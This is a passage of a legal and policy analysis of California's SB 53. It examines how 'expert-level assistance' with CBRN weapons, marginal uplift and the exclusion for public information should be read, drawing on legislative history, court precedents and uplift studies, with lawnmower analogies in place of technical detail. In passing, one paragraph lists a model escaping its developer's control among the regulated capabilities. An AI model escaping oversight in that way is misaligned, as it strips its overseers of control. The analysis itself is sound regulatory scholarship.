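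Researchers can instead estimate the risk indirectly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a scenario into parameters and uses historical rates, case studies and incident reports to estimate each one for a world without language models. It then estimates what changes when attackers have a model, and the difference is the marginal risk. At least one specialist reviews every scenario in full. Experiments can supply some of the figures for the parts of a task that people can safely attempt.

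The results of this comparison will be uncertain. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that findings from harmless tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones, partly because the main concern is what the most determined users can do rather than how much an average volunteer improves. The absolute reading does not avoid this uncertainty, because a developer that has graded the model's help must still estimate how likely that help is to lead to deaths.

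Timing is a bigger problem for the relative reading. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the day they deploy a model, so they would have to run an uplift study before release or estimate the result from studies of earlier models, which may understate what the new model can do.

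A study done before release can also go out of date. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but later fine-tuning can weaken its safety protections. The framework therefore recommends setting triggers in advance for re-evaluating what the model adds, rather than treating the comparison at release as final.

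## The case for applying both tests

The combined reading requires help that is expert-level and goes beyond public sources, so it excludes both a chatbot that recites the library's mower manual and one that gives a beginner clumsy but useful tips.

### A sequence of three steps

A developer could apply the combined reading in this order:

1. Is the assistance expert-level? Specialists grade the model's help as a whole, without considering what else the user had.
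2. Is the information already public in a substantially similar form? The developer compares the help with sources other than foundation models and sets aside whatever those sources already contain.
3. Does what remains materially contribute to the harm? The developer considers whether the remaining help would make a difference to an incident of the size that SB 53 covers.

Suppose a chatbot gives ten instructions for repairing a mower that won't start, and a master mechanic approves the whole answer. Nine of the instructions are in the free manual, and the tenth is not available from any other source. If the engine won't start without the tenth, the answer passes all three steps. If the tenth only makes the repair less messy, the answer fails the third step, even though the mechanic was right to approve it.

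The order of the steps can change the result. A developer that removed the nine public instructions first would grade only the remaining tip, which might look too simple to be expert-level even if the repair depended on it. The statute's wording supports grading the whole answer first, because "expert-level" describes "assistance", while the exclusion removes only "information". Doing so also stops a developer from dividing an expert answer into pieces that each look ordinary.

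SB 53's requirements are cumulative. The deaths or property damage must arise from an incident in which the model does one of the listed things, such as giving expert-level help with weapons, so that help isn't enough without a material contribution to harm on that scale. Some summaries obscure this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the deaths and the weapons help in separate bullet points. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) joins the deaths, the weapons and the property damage with "or".

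### How much of this is inference

No court or agency has adopted this reading. The three steps combine phrases from different parts of the definition, and SB 53 does not itself set them out.

The first two steps follow the text closely, but the third requires more interpretation. "Materially contribute" describes the effect of the developer's activity, and the statute does not require a developer to measure only what remains after the exclusion. Supporters can argue that the exclusion would otherwise achieve little, since a developer would set aside the risk from public information and then count the same information again when judging the contribution. This argument is sensible, but a court would have to accept it and also read "materially contribute" as a counterfactual test, which California's negligence cases support but SB 53 does not require.

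Other parts of the law are unsettled too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, treats even basic matters, such as how detailed a developer's safety framework should be, as choices for California to make during implementation.

### Amazon's two-part threshold

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), published for the Paris AI summit months before SB 53 became law, explicitly requires both tests. It sets a threshold for CBRN weapons. If a model reaches the threshold, Amazon promises not to release it publicly without appropriate safeguards.

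A model reaches the threshold if it can provide "expert-level, interactive instruction" that gives "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". The uplift must also be enough to "enable a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". A model has to meet every part of this standard. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) still used this threshold in January 2026 to test one of Amazon's models.

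Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks requires material uplift for a moderately skilled attacker but does not mention expert-level instruction, so the company evidently treats the two as separate requirements. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Amazon researchers, also defines them separately. It compares expert-level instruction to the work of a teacher with a relevant PhD and experience teaching non-experts, and defines material uplift as an improvement on what public research or tools allow. The distinction matters in practice, because the model tested in the paper gave some expert-level instruction in all four weapons fields but material uplift in only one.

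Amazon's threshold is narrower than the combined reading of SB 53. It covers only help that lets someone both produce and deploy a weapon, whereas SB 53 covers help with creation or release. SB 53 doesn't require the help to be interactive or work reliably, and it doesn't limit the recipient to non-specialists. Amazon also compares what people can do with and without the model, while SB 53's exclusion compares the model's information with public sources. A developer that copied Amazon's wording into its SB 53 framework could miss help that the statute covers, such as expert-level advice on only one stage of the work.

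Amazon's framework is weak evidence of what California's legislators meant, since the company wrote it for its own use. If anything, it helps opponents of the combined reading, because Amazon explicitly included the comparison with public tools in its threshold and the Legislature could have done the same.

Krishna and colleagues also show that a model can provide real uplift without crossing such a threshold. An outside study with nearly 800 participants placed Amazon's model below the overall CBRN threshold but found a meaningful improvement in plans involving radiological weapons. Amazon strengthened the model's filters and monitoring even though it was below the threshold. Krishna and colleagues do not say which part of the threshold the model failed to meet, so it may not have been the expert-level requirement.

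### Five cases under three readings

The table applies each reading to mower repairs, on the assumption that the manual in the first case is easy to find and the advice in the third is both expert-level and essential to the repair. The second case depends on the disputed assumption that the exclusion covers the separate facts but not the plan made from them. The help in the last two cases is not public in similar form.

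| Case | Absolute reading | Relative reading | Combined reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published manual restated | Does not count, because of the exclusion | Does not count, because it adds little | Does not count: fails step 2 |
| Public facts assembled into a plan for one user's mower | Counts if a specialist would approve the plan | Counts if the user would have struggled to assemble it | Counts only if both are true |
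| Advice found in no public source | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Expert-level help that adds little for this user | Counts | Does not count | Does not count: fails step 3 |
| Mediocre help that adds much for a novice | Does not count | Counts | Does not count: fails step 1 |

In the first and third cases, the choice of baseline doesn't change the result: a recited manual falls outside the definition, and essential expert advice with no public source falls within it.

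The three readings can disagree about the second case. If a patient hobbyist could have made the same plan in an evening, only the absolute reading would count the chatbot's version. If a beginner could never have made it, all three readings would count the plan if a specialist approved it, but only the relative reading would count it if it was useful but amateurish.

In the fourth case, the absolute reading gives a different result from the other two. If the engineer at the mower factory would have worked out the cause of the vibration by lunchtime anyway, the chatbot's expert explanation made almost no difference. The chatbot's answer fails the combined reading only because the third step is counterfactual. If "materially contribute" meant only that the help played a large part in what happened, her reliance on the chatbot would be enough, and the combined reading would give the same result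 as the absolute one.

A developer also can't clear a model by pointing to one engineer who gained little from it. To rely on the fourth case, the developer would have to show that the model's help adds little for anyone who might plausibly misuse it.

### Large uplift below expert level

The fifth case is the most awkward one for the combined reading. Suppose 5% of novices can repair a certain mower in an afternoon without a chatbot, and mechanics grade two chatbots out of 100, with 70 as the expert standard:

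| Chatbot | Mechanics' grade | Novices who succeed with it | Uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, which gives rough but simple advice | 40 | 45% | 40 points |
| B, which writes for professionals | 85 | 15% | 10 points |

Only chatbot B passes the first step, but chatbot A produces four times as many extra successes. If these were weapons cases, a developer using either the combined reading or the absolute reading could leave the more dangerous model out of its account of catastrophic risk.

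Novices are central to the concern about AI and weapons. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes an emerging consensus on a threshold of "non-expert uplift". *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the expert report Newsom commissioned before SB 53 found growing evidence that foundation models contribute to weapons risks "for novices". SB 53's findings cite that report and describe the act as a response to the risks it identified.

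Defenders of the combined reading can reply that making a mass-casualty weapon is much harder than repairing a mower, so mediocre help would rarely enable a novice to finish one. The gap may well be small for the most difficult work. But long projects usually have easier stages too, and rough advice might be enough to get a novice through one of them.

Counting expert tutoring as expert-level help partly closes the gap, because chatbot A might teach well even though its technical answers are crude. But the definition would still exclude help that is mediocre as both information and teaching, however many novices succeeded with it.

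Developers can also go further than the definition. AGORA's copy of the act allows a safety framework to include "multiple-tiered thresholds", so a company could set a lower tier for any large improvement in novices' results, however specialists graded the help. But the act doesn't require this tier, and the companies least worried about novices are the least likely to adopt it.

### Whether two hurdles make the law too narrow

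Critics can object that the definition is already narrow enough, because it covers only large models and large harms. Applying both tests gives a developer two ways to conclude that it has nothing to report.

Requiring both tests to flag a model also increases the chance of missing a dangerous one. If the expert grade and the comparison with public sources each miss one dangerous model in five, and their errors are independent, a developer that requires both would miss 36% of dangerous models, compared with 20% with either test alone. But requiring both also reduces false alarms. If each test wrongly flags one harmless model in five, again independently, the false alarm rate falls from 20% to 4%. Both changes are smaller if the tests tend to make the same mistakes.

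That is a poor trade if a false alarm leads only to an extra disclosure, as it often would under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that the act doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found, even a substantial one.

Supporters of the combined reading reply that SB 53 is meant for extreme risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted it among the few state bills designed for potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The act's findings refer to serious harms from "the very most advanced" systems and acknowledge that models behind the frontier may need more legislation later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, treats this narrowness as a strength.

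This reply explains why the law leaves out small companies and minor harms, but not why the help must be expert-level. If mediocre advice enabled a novice to kill more than 50 people, the result would be extreme by the act's own measure. The better defence of the first hurdle is that the Legislature wrote "expert-level", and a developer or court can't ignore the phrase just because a different test would catch more dangerous models. The exclusion similarly supports the second hurdle, at least where the information is already public.

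The Legislature could close the gap by covering any assistance that greatly increases a novice's chance of causing a catastrophe. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety law by November 16. According to Jefferson Public Radio, he wanted proposals on outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks, emergency shutdown switches and wider incident reporting. None of those changes would by itself define "expert-level."

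## What the legislative record shows about the intended comparison

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Together, the drafts of the two bills contain several ways of comparing a model with what people could do without it. An early draft of SB 1047 contained something very close to the relative reading.

### A counterfactual test in SB 1047

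The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analysed the version of March 20, 2024, which applied to models with a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if it could help people cause certain harms, including a mass-casualty attack with a CBRN weapon, and those harms were "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Covered models were those trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any likely to perform about as well.

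To apply this definition to the lawnmower, a developer would have to know how hard the repair is for people without the chatbot, which a control group measures. The draft also set part of the baseline by making the comparison with having no covered model, so a developer couldn't argue that its own model was harmless because a rival's was equally powerful. The developer could still point to weaker AI models, books and search engines.

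The draft didn't define "significantly" more difficult. In the invented trial, the chatbot helped 3 more people in 20 than a search engine alone, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that was enough. Developers also had to consider the question before training, when nobody could test the model yet. To avoid the bill's main safeguards, a developer had to certify at that stage, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability.

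### The "ordinary person"

The bill no longer contained the definition when both houses passed it in late August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) instead covered "critical harm" that a model "caused or materially enabled". It excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" elsewhere, but it did not count covered models or modified versions of them as public sources.

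The drafters had largely stopped asking how hard it would be to cause the harm without the model, and instead asked whether the information was available elsewhere. But the comparison still included a person, and it isn't clear what that person had to be able to do.

Information might count as accessible to an "ordinary person" if that person could obtain it without special access or unusual effort. A repair manual in a public library would then qualify even if only an engineer could follow it. Alternatively, the phrase might require that the person could also understand the information, which would exclude the manual. The first reading fits the word "accessible" better. Under either reading, "reasonably" would probably have excluded a manual buried so deep in search results that hardly any novice would find it.

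The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says the public-information exclusion means that the bill "only includes marginal risks", and adds that judges would often ask whether an attacker could have caused the harm anyway. This is the closest the 2024 material comes to treating such an exclusion as a marginal-risk test. However, the summary is unsigned and undated, and it explains a bill that never became law. It also bases the question about the attacker on a different clause, which excluded harm that the developer's activities had not "caused or materially enabled".

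SB 53 doesn't repeat that clause. It requires a developer's activity to "materially contribute" to the harm, a phrase that SB 1047 used only when dealing with other software. Enabling something means making it possible, but people can contribute to things that would have happened without them. The change makes a counterfactual test of causation somewhat harder to defend, although California's negligence cases still support one.

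### "Dangerous capability" in the drafts of SB 53

SB 53 included the phrase "expert-level assistance" before the public-information exclusion was added. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the July 8, 2025 version for a hearing on July 16. That version defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do one of four things, the first of which was to provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Under a separate definition, a catastrophic risk existed if the developer's activities would materially contribute to mass harm from an incident "involving a dangerous capability".

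The best evidence in the drafts for the absolute reading of "expert-level" is that the phrase began as part of a definition of what a model can do, with no mention of search engines or other sources. Wiener knew how to write a comparison, having included one in the definition of "hazardous capability" a year earlier, but he left it out of this definition.

The committee's proposed amendments distinguished dangerous capabilities from catastrophic risks. They would have required developers to disclose their thresholds for both and to report the first time a model reached either kind of threshold. A developer could therefore have had to report a capability without first deciding that it created a catastrophic risk.

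By September, the Legislature had merged the two definitions into one. It kept the words about expert-level weapons assistance but narrowed the cyberattack wording. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected that existing software could already assist in one. The final act dropped assistance and covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

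### When the exclusion appeared

The July amendments contain no exclusion for public information. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, dates the next two rounds of amendments to September 2 and September 5. The September 5 version includes the exclusion, so the Assembly added it in one of those two rounds.

September 5 is more likely. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said at the start of its September 11 hearing that the bill had returned because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). But neither her statement nor the committee's list of changes since July proves that the exclusion was one of those amendments. The list combines both rounds of amendments. For example, it includes the increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million, which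 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's floor analysis shows was already in the September 2 version.

Either date left little time for debate. At the September 11 hearing, each side could call two witnesses, who had two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 to 8. The Senate's earlier vote of 37 to 0 was in May, so it isn't evidence of what senators thought of the exclusion.

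The wording differs from SB 1047's in three ways:

| Question | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as enacted in 2025 | Likely effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to get the information? | It must be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | It must be "publicly accessible" | Wider, because obscure sources count more easily |
| How similar must the public version be? | The bill has no separate test of similarity | It must be "in a substantially similar form" | Uncertain, because paraphrases can count but the form now matters |
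| Which AI sources do not count? | Covered models and their derivatives | Foundation models | Narrower, because smaller AI models no longer count |

Removing "reasonably" and "ordinary person" gives a developer a better argument that the buried mower manual is public. The exclusion also no longer mentions who might be looking for the information, so it gives less support for a test of what novices can do. The deletion of "ordinary person" is some evidence that the Legislature did not want to protect novices in particular.

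SB 53's similarity wording could help or hurt a developer. It lets the developer rely on a public source that gives the same instructions in different words. But the developer would have a harder case if its chatbot turned facts from three chapters of a public manual into a numbered repair plan. Under SB 1047, it could argue that an ordinary person could already get all the information, while under SB 53 it must also argue that the chapters and the plan are similar in form.

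The committee didn't explain any of these changes. Courts sometimes infer a change of meaning when a legislature rewords a law, but the inference is weaker here because SB 1047 never became law. The drafters of SB 53 may only have wanted a shorter clause.

### What the opponents asked for

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exclusion among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The idea may have come from the Chamber of Commerce and its allies, whose letter the committee had reprinted in July. They wanted the bill to leave out several things, including "publicly available data", "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation". If "federation operation" was a slip for federal operations, the three items closely match the act's exclusions for public information, harm involving other software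 and lawful federal activity.

In the same letter, the groups also asked for SB 53 to "better align with the marginal risk standard" in a report by the expert working group that Newsom had set up after his veto. They described this request as the most important. They evidently didn't think an exclusion for public data would achieve this alignment on its own, since they asked for both.

The Legislature granted the exclusion but didn't write a general marginal-risk standard into the definition. This favours the absolute reading, because courts hesitate to read into a statute what a party asked legislators for and didn't get. However, legislators may have thought the exclusion met both requests. In the extracts the committee printed from their September letter, the groups still complained about matters such as company size, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, but no longer about marginal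 risk. They may have been satisfied on that point or given up on it.

The bill's supporters had a different view of what it took from the working group. In a July letter, the Secure AI Project (one of the bill's sponsors) and its allies named four recommendations that SB 53 would carry out: published safety protocols, disclosure of tests before release, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The letter doesn't mention marginal risk, but that may be only because the supporters were listing duties rather than discussing definitions.

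Opponents had also called the definition vague. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained in July that the definition lacked "clear and objective thresholds". The Legislature later narrowed it in several ways but never defined "expert-level".

### Search engines and the working group

The strongest evidence for the relative reading is in the Assembly committee's September analysis, which quoted the working group's advice that policymakers "center their calculus around the marginal risk". The group asked whether foundation models pose risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. Three academics and policy experts led the panel that produced the group's June 2025 report. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report, had also co-written the six-step marginal-risk framework with Kapoor.

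The working group's baseline was earlier technology. Like SB 53's exclusion, it left out rival AI models.

The committee justified the choice of capabilities in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk by arguing that each would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. It explained the weapons clause by comparing frontier models with search engines. A search engine might direct someone to information, it wrote, but a frontier model can "synthesize that information and guide a user".

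Almost the same passage appears in the July analysis, which was written before the exclusion was added. Supporters of the relative reading can therefore argue that the committee saw marginal risk as the purpose of the whole definition, including the words "expert-level", and not just of the exclusion. The trade groups disagreed with the committee, since they complained in their July letter that the definition did not focus on the unique risks of advanced AI.

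But the passage doesn't show that developers have to make the comparison themselves. The working group was advising policymakers, and the committee quoted it while discussing which risks the law should cover. The Legislature could have followed the advice by comparing models with search engines once, then listing the capabilities that worried it. Developers would then have to address those capabilities, but they wouldn't have to repeat the comparison.

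On this view, the Legislature thought search engines could not provide expert-level help, so a developer only needs to ask whether its model provides it. The committee's words fit this view at least as well as they fit a duty to measure uplift. They also suggest what "expert-level" might include. If the important difference from a search engine is that a model can guide its user, tutoring should count as well as accurate answers.

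The committee did not write carefully enough for a court to rely on every word. In its September discussion, it still describes the definition as covering a "large developer" and a "foundation model", although the bill by then referred to frontier developers and frontier models. It also leaves out the exclusion where a reader would expect the committee to connect it with marginal risk. Its claim that every listed capability once required expert knowledge makes sense for weapons and cyberattacks but is a strange description of a model escaping its developer's control.

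The committee also did not insist on a baseline when it discussed the evidence. It cited an exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training used chatbots to explore how to make biological weapons, and it concluded that these tools could lower barriers to sensitive knowledge. The exercise appears to be the early study that Peppin and colleagues criticised for not comparing chatbots with the internet. The committee was clearly worried about what untrained people might gain from a model, and it raised that concern without requiring a control group.

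Senator Wiener's office quoted the working group's finding about novices in a press release. The finding fits a concern about uplift, but it provides little guidance on how a developer should test for it, and an expert tutor also helps novices.

### How a court might use these documents

California courts start with the words of a statute and usually consult its history only when the words are ambiguous. "Expert-level" is ambiguous enough to justify consulting the history. Courts often use committee analyses because legislators could read them before voting, but an analysis can only help a court choose between meanings that the words allow. For example, an analysis could support reading "expert-level" assistance to include patient guidance, but it couldn't add a rule that a model must improve novices' success by a particular amount.

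A court would give the September analysis some weight because the Assembly committee prepared it for a vote on the bill, and the full Assembly voted the next day. The court would have less reason to assume that senators relied on it. Courts are more cautious about lobbying letters and individual legislators' views. The trade groups' July letter is useful mainly because the committee reprinted it, which makes it good evidence of what legislators had heard but not of what they accepted.

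Laws in other states are even weaker evidence of what California's legislators intended. The Assembly committee noted that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then awaiting the governor's decision, defined the relevant risks similarly. But California's legislators didn't write or vote on that text. If New York or Illinois later adopted California's exclusion, that would show that their legislators found the wording useful, but it wouldn't show what California's legislators meant by it in September 2025.

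### What the record supports for each reading

The best evidence for the absolute reading is that "expert-level assistance" began as a description of a model's capacity and did not change when the Legislature added the exclusion. A developer can reasonably grade the help first, without a control group, and then check for public sources. It is harder to argue from the record that comparisons are irrelevant, because the committee used one to explain why the weapons clause was included.

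Supporters of the relative reading can show that marginal risk influenced the bill, but they have trouble showing that the Legislature wanted developers to measure it. The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 had a test that would have required developers to do so, but Wiener did not use its wording, or any similar wording, in SB 53. Even though SB 1047 failed, the abandoned test counts against the relative reading because it shows that a clear alternative was available.

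The record supports the first two steps of the combined reading well: the grade and the check for public information. The third step asks whether the remaining help makes a difference to the harm, and it depends on the phrase "materially contribute". The July draft supports treating this question as separate from the model's capability, but neither Assembly analysis addresses whether answering it requires a counterfactual. A developer that wants to discount expert-level help because its users could have managed without that help will therefore have to rely mostly on the negligence cases. The committee's interest in marginal risk gives the argument only general support.

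## Whether assembling scattered public facts falls within the exclusion

A chatbot that recites a public manual is an easy case for the exclusion. But a chatbot can also combine facts from many public sources into something nobody has published. The developer then has to decide whether to look for public copies of the separate facts or of the combination.

### A procedure from twelve manuals

Suppose someone wants to rebuild the engine of an old lawnmower whose maker closed decades ago. No manual for the engine survives, but twelve free manuals for similar engines each cover part of the job. A chatbot uses them to write a procedure with 30 steps:

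- It takes 24 steps directly from one manual or another.
- For 3 steps, it finds two conflicting instructions and chooses the right one each time.
- For 1 step, it corrects a misprint that appears in every manual covering that step.
- It rewrites 2 steps because the user doesn't have a special tool.

Under a fact-by-fact interpretation of "substantially similar form", the exclusion applies if each fact is public somewhere. The developer would look up each step separately and find 27 of the 30 in the manuals. The two workarounds might be in a general guide to hand tools, which would leave only the corrected misprint without a public source.

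This interpretation makes the word "form" nearly redundant, because the Legislature could have stopped at "publicly accessible". Its supporters can reply that "substantially similar form" only lets a developer rely on a source with different wording, but that explains "substantially similar" better than it explains "form".

It also leaves out part of what the chatbot did. For the three conflicting steps, both the right and the wrong instructions are public, and a person choosing at random would have a one in eight chance of getting all three right. The chatbot's answer shows which instructions to trust, which none of the manuals does.

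On a single-source interpretation, the exclusion applies if one public source contains the assembled content. No source contains anything like the whole procedure, so the exclusion would not cover the procedure as a whole, although the developer could still exclude a group of steps that appear together in one manual. If a hobbyist had posted the same 30 steps online, the exclusion would cover the chatbot's version even with different wording.

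The act refers to "a source", which slightly favours this interpretation, but California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also compared the model's information with "a publicly available source" when it summarised the exclusion. In any case, the source must contain the assembled procedure and not just the separate facts behind it, so putting all twelve manuals into one download would not change the result.

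On an equal-use interpretation, the exclusion applies only if the public source is about as useful to the same person as the model's answer. An experienced mechanic might do almost as well with the twelve manuals as with the chatbot, so the exclusion would apply to her. It would not apply to a novice who received the same answer but could not have assembled it from the manuals.

The equal-use interpretation reflects the worry about novices, but it has the least support in the text, because SB 53's exclusion has no equivalent of SB 1047's "ordinary person". A developer also can't know who every user will be. This interpretation would also turn the exclusion into a test of uplift, so a counterfactual reading of "materially contribute" would add little.

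| What the chatbot provides | Fact by fact | Single source | Equal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrased page from one manual | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if the user could follow the page |
| The 30-step procedure, which nobody has published | Mostly excluded | Not excluded as a whole | Excluded for a skilled mechanic but not for a novice |
| The same procedure, which a hobbyist has posted in plain language | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded for most users |
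| The same procedure, which a hobbyist has posted in trade jargon | Excluded | Probably excluded | Not excluded for a novice |

The single-source interpretation fits the wording best because it gives "form" a meaning. A developer can also apply it by comparing documents, without running a trial.

### Which contributions are information

The exclusion removes only "information", while the weapons clause covers "assistance". A rough test for telling them apart is whether somebody could have printed the same thing before the user asked. Somebody could have printed 30 steps in the right order, but not a response to a photograph of the user's engine.

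| What the model adds | In the mower example | Information or assistance? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Locates the twelve manuals | Assistance, though the facts it finds are information |
| Selecting | Leaves out pages about other engines | The work is assistance, but the selection is information |
| Ordering | Puts steps from different manuals in sequence | The work is assistance, but the sequence is information |
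| Resolving contradictions | Chooses between conflicting instructions | Mostly information, because a correction sheet could contain it |
| Tailoring | Replaces steps that need a missing tool | Both |
| Troubleshooting in dialogue | Responds when the engine still won't start | Mostly assistance |

Selecting and ordering facts are the hardest to classify. A developer could argue that an ordered procedure is information, so the exclusion can apply to it. That seems right, but on the single-source interpretation the developer must still find a public source with roughly the same procedure.

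Tailoring is both information and assistance. Somebody could have printed a version for people without the special tool, but a printed sheet can't detect that this user needs that version. Troubleshooting isn't always pure assistance either. Many manuals contain fault-finding charts, and a chatbot that only reads out such a chart is providing public information one line at a time. It does more when it responds to a symptom the chart doesn't cover.

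Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, described several of these contributions when he compared language models with search engines. He wrote that models can combine knowledge from many sources, adapt it for non-experts and point out things the user didn't know to ask about. He also thought they could become useful for troubleshooting laboratory work. But he considered it an open question whether the models of the time taught sensitive subjects better than search engines did. His comparison helps identify what a model might add, but it can't show how much a current model adds.

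Sandbrink also discussed knowledge that people rarely write down. Some of it is physical, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, which a chatbot may not help much with. Some can be put into words but seldom is, like a mechanic's trick for freeing a stuck bolt. A chatbot that explains the trick is giving information, but there may be no public document to compare it with, even if every mechanic knows the trick. The developer would have to argue that a mechanic who answers anyone's questions is a publicly accessible source, which is a strained reading of the phrase.

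The legislative record doesn't explain why the exclusion mentions only information. The trade groups had asked for an exclusion for "publicly available data", so the drafters may simply have been responding to that request. The limit also makes practical sense, because a library can hold the same page that a chatbot produces but not the conversation in which the chatbot works out what went wrong. Export rules similarly distinguish published information from services.

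The drafters may instead have used "information" loosely, to mean anything a chatbot writes, including each reply in a troubleshooting conversation. That reading would add only generic replies to the exclusion, such as advice to check the spark plug, because a reply about one user's half-assembled engine will rarely have a public counterpart.

### Scattered records and a single summary

US law has dealt with combining public facts in other settings. The closest analogy is the U.S. Supreme Court case *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), about rap sheets, the FBI's summaries of people's criminal histories. A CBS journalist and a press organisation used the Freedom of Information Act to request any "matters of public record" in the rap sheet of a man named Charles Medico. They argued that he had little privacy left to protect because the events in it were already public.

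The appeals court had largely agreed. It told the trial court to find out whether the information was publicly available at its source, and suggested that the government might simply refer the journalists to the agencies that held the original records. This approach resembles the fact-by-fact interpretation of SB 53.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Seven justices found "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. They accepted that a person could have a privacy interest in keeping the summary hard to obtain, even if a diligent researcher could find every item in it. The other two justices agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning.

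This supports treating an assembled procedure as different in form from the separate pages behind it. The decision also supports the single-source interpretation over the equal-use one, because the justices said the requester's identity and the purpose of the request didn't matter. They compared the summary with the scattered records without asking how good this particular journalist was at searching archives.

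But the case was about privacy. The justices weighed Medico's privacy interest against the public interest in learning what the government was doing, and a rap sheet revealed little about that. They also relied on other laws that restricted such summaries. In 47 states, the public had only limited access to them even though the individual events were public. SB 53 has no similar legal background, and a mower procedure can be dangerous or useful without exposing anyone's past.

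The decision also dates from a time when gathering the records could mean visiting offices around the country. Twelve manuals on the first page of search results are much less scattered. A developer could reasonably argue that a collection that was obscure in 1989 would be easy to assemble now, although this argument applies more to finding the manuals than to resolving the conflicts between them.

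### A new relationship between unclassified facts

The rules for government secrets contain a more precise test. Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship". The relationship must itself meet the standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

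Under this test, stapling the twelve mower manuals together reveals nothing new, but a procedure reveals a new relationship if it shows which of two conflicting instructions fits this engine, or that a step from one manual has to come before a step from another. A developer could borrow the test by listing the relationships in the model's answer and checking whether any public source already contains them.

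The order's other rules don't fit SB 53. It applies only to information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so an official can't use it to classify a private hobbyist's notes. "Unclassified" also doesn't mean public, since an agency may hold unclassified papers that nobody outside has seen. Under the order, officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need, whereas SB 53 calls for liberal construction to achieve its purposes. Someone unsure about a borderline compilation would therefore lean towards leaving it unclassified under the order, but might lean towards disclosing a risk under SB 53.

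### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, is the only one of these precedents about weapons. The government wanted to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. The defendants said the article contained only public information that any diligent person could find. The government replied that much of the information was not public. It also argued that it could restrict even public information that became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

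Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed technical parts. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, it was one of the few US decisions to block publication of a story. The judge acknowledged that some of the material was already scattered across public sources, but he found the article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything published before. He wrote that not all the data was public "in the same fashion", a phrase close to SB 53's "substantially similar form".

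The judge also gave weight to the skill needed to assemble public facts. Morland needed enough expertise to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and make educated guesses. The judge mentioned the scientist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in a magazine that anyone could buy. Very few readers could have done that calculation.

Judge Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building such a weapon also requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he worried that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and finish sooner. Supporters of the relative reading can use this reasoning, since the harm he described was that the country could finish sooner than it would have without the article.

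One of his arguments is weaker. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first successful US test, and he took this as a reason to doubt that the information was easy to obtain. But he had just explained that building one takes much more than information, so the low number could mean either that the information was hard to assemble or that the other requirements were hard to meet.

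A larger obstacle to using the case to support the single-source interpretation is that Judge Warren also found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, so he didn't have to decide whether combining purely public facts would have been enough. He was applying the Atomic Energy Act, whose definition of restricted data covered "all data" on certain nuclear subjects unless the government had declassified it, whereas SB 53 expressly excludes public information. The government dropped the case later in 1979 after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether he was right.

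### Trade secrets made of public parts

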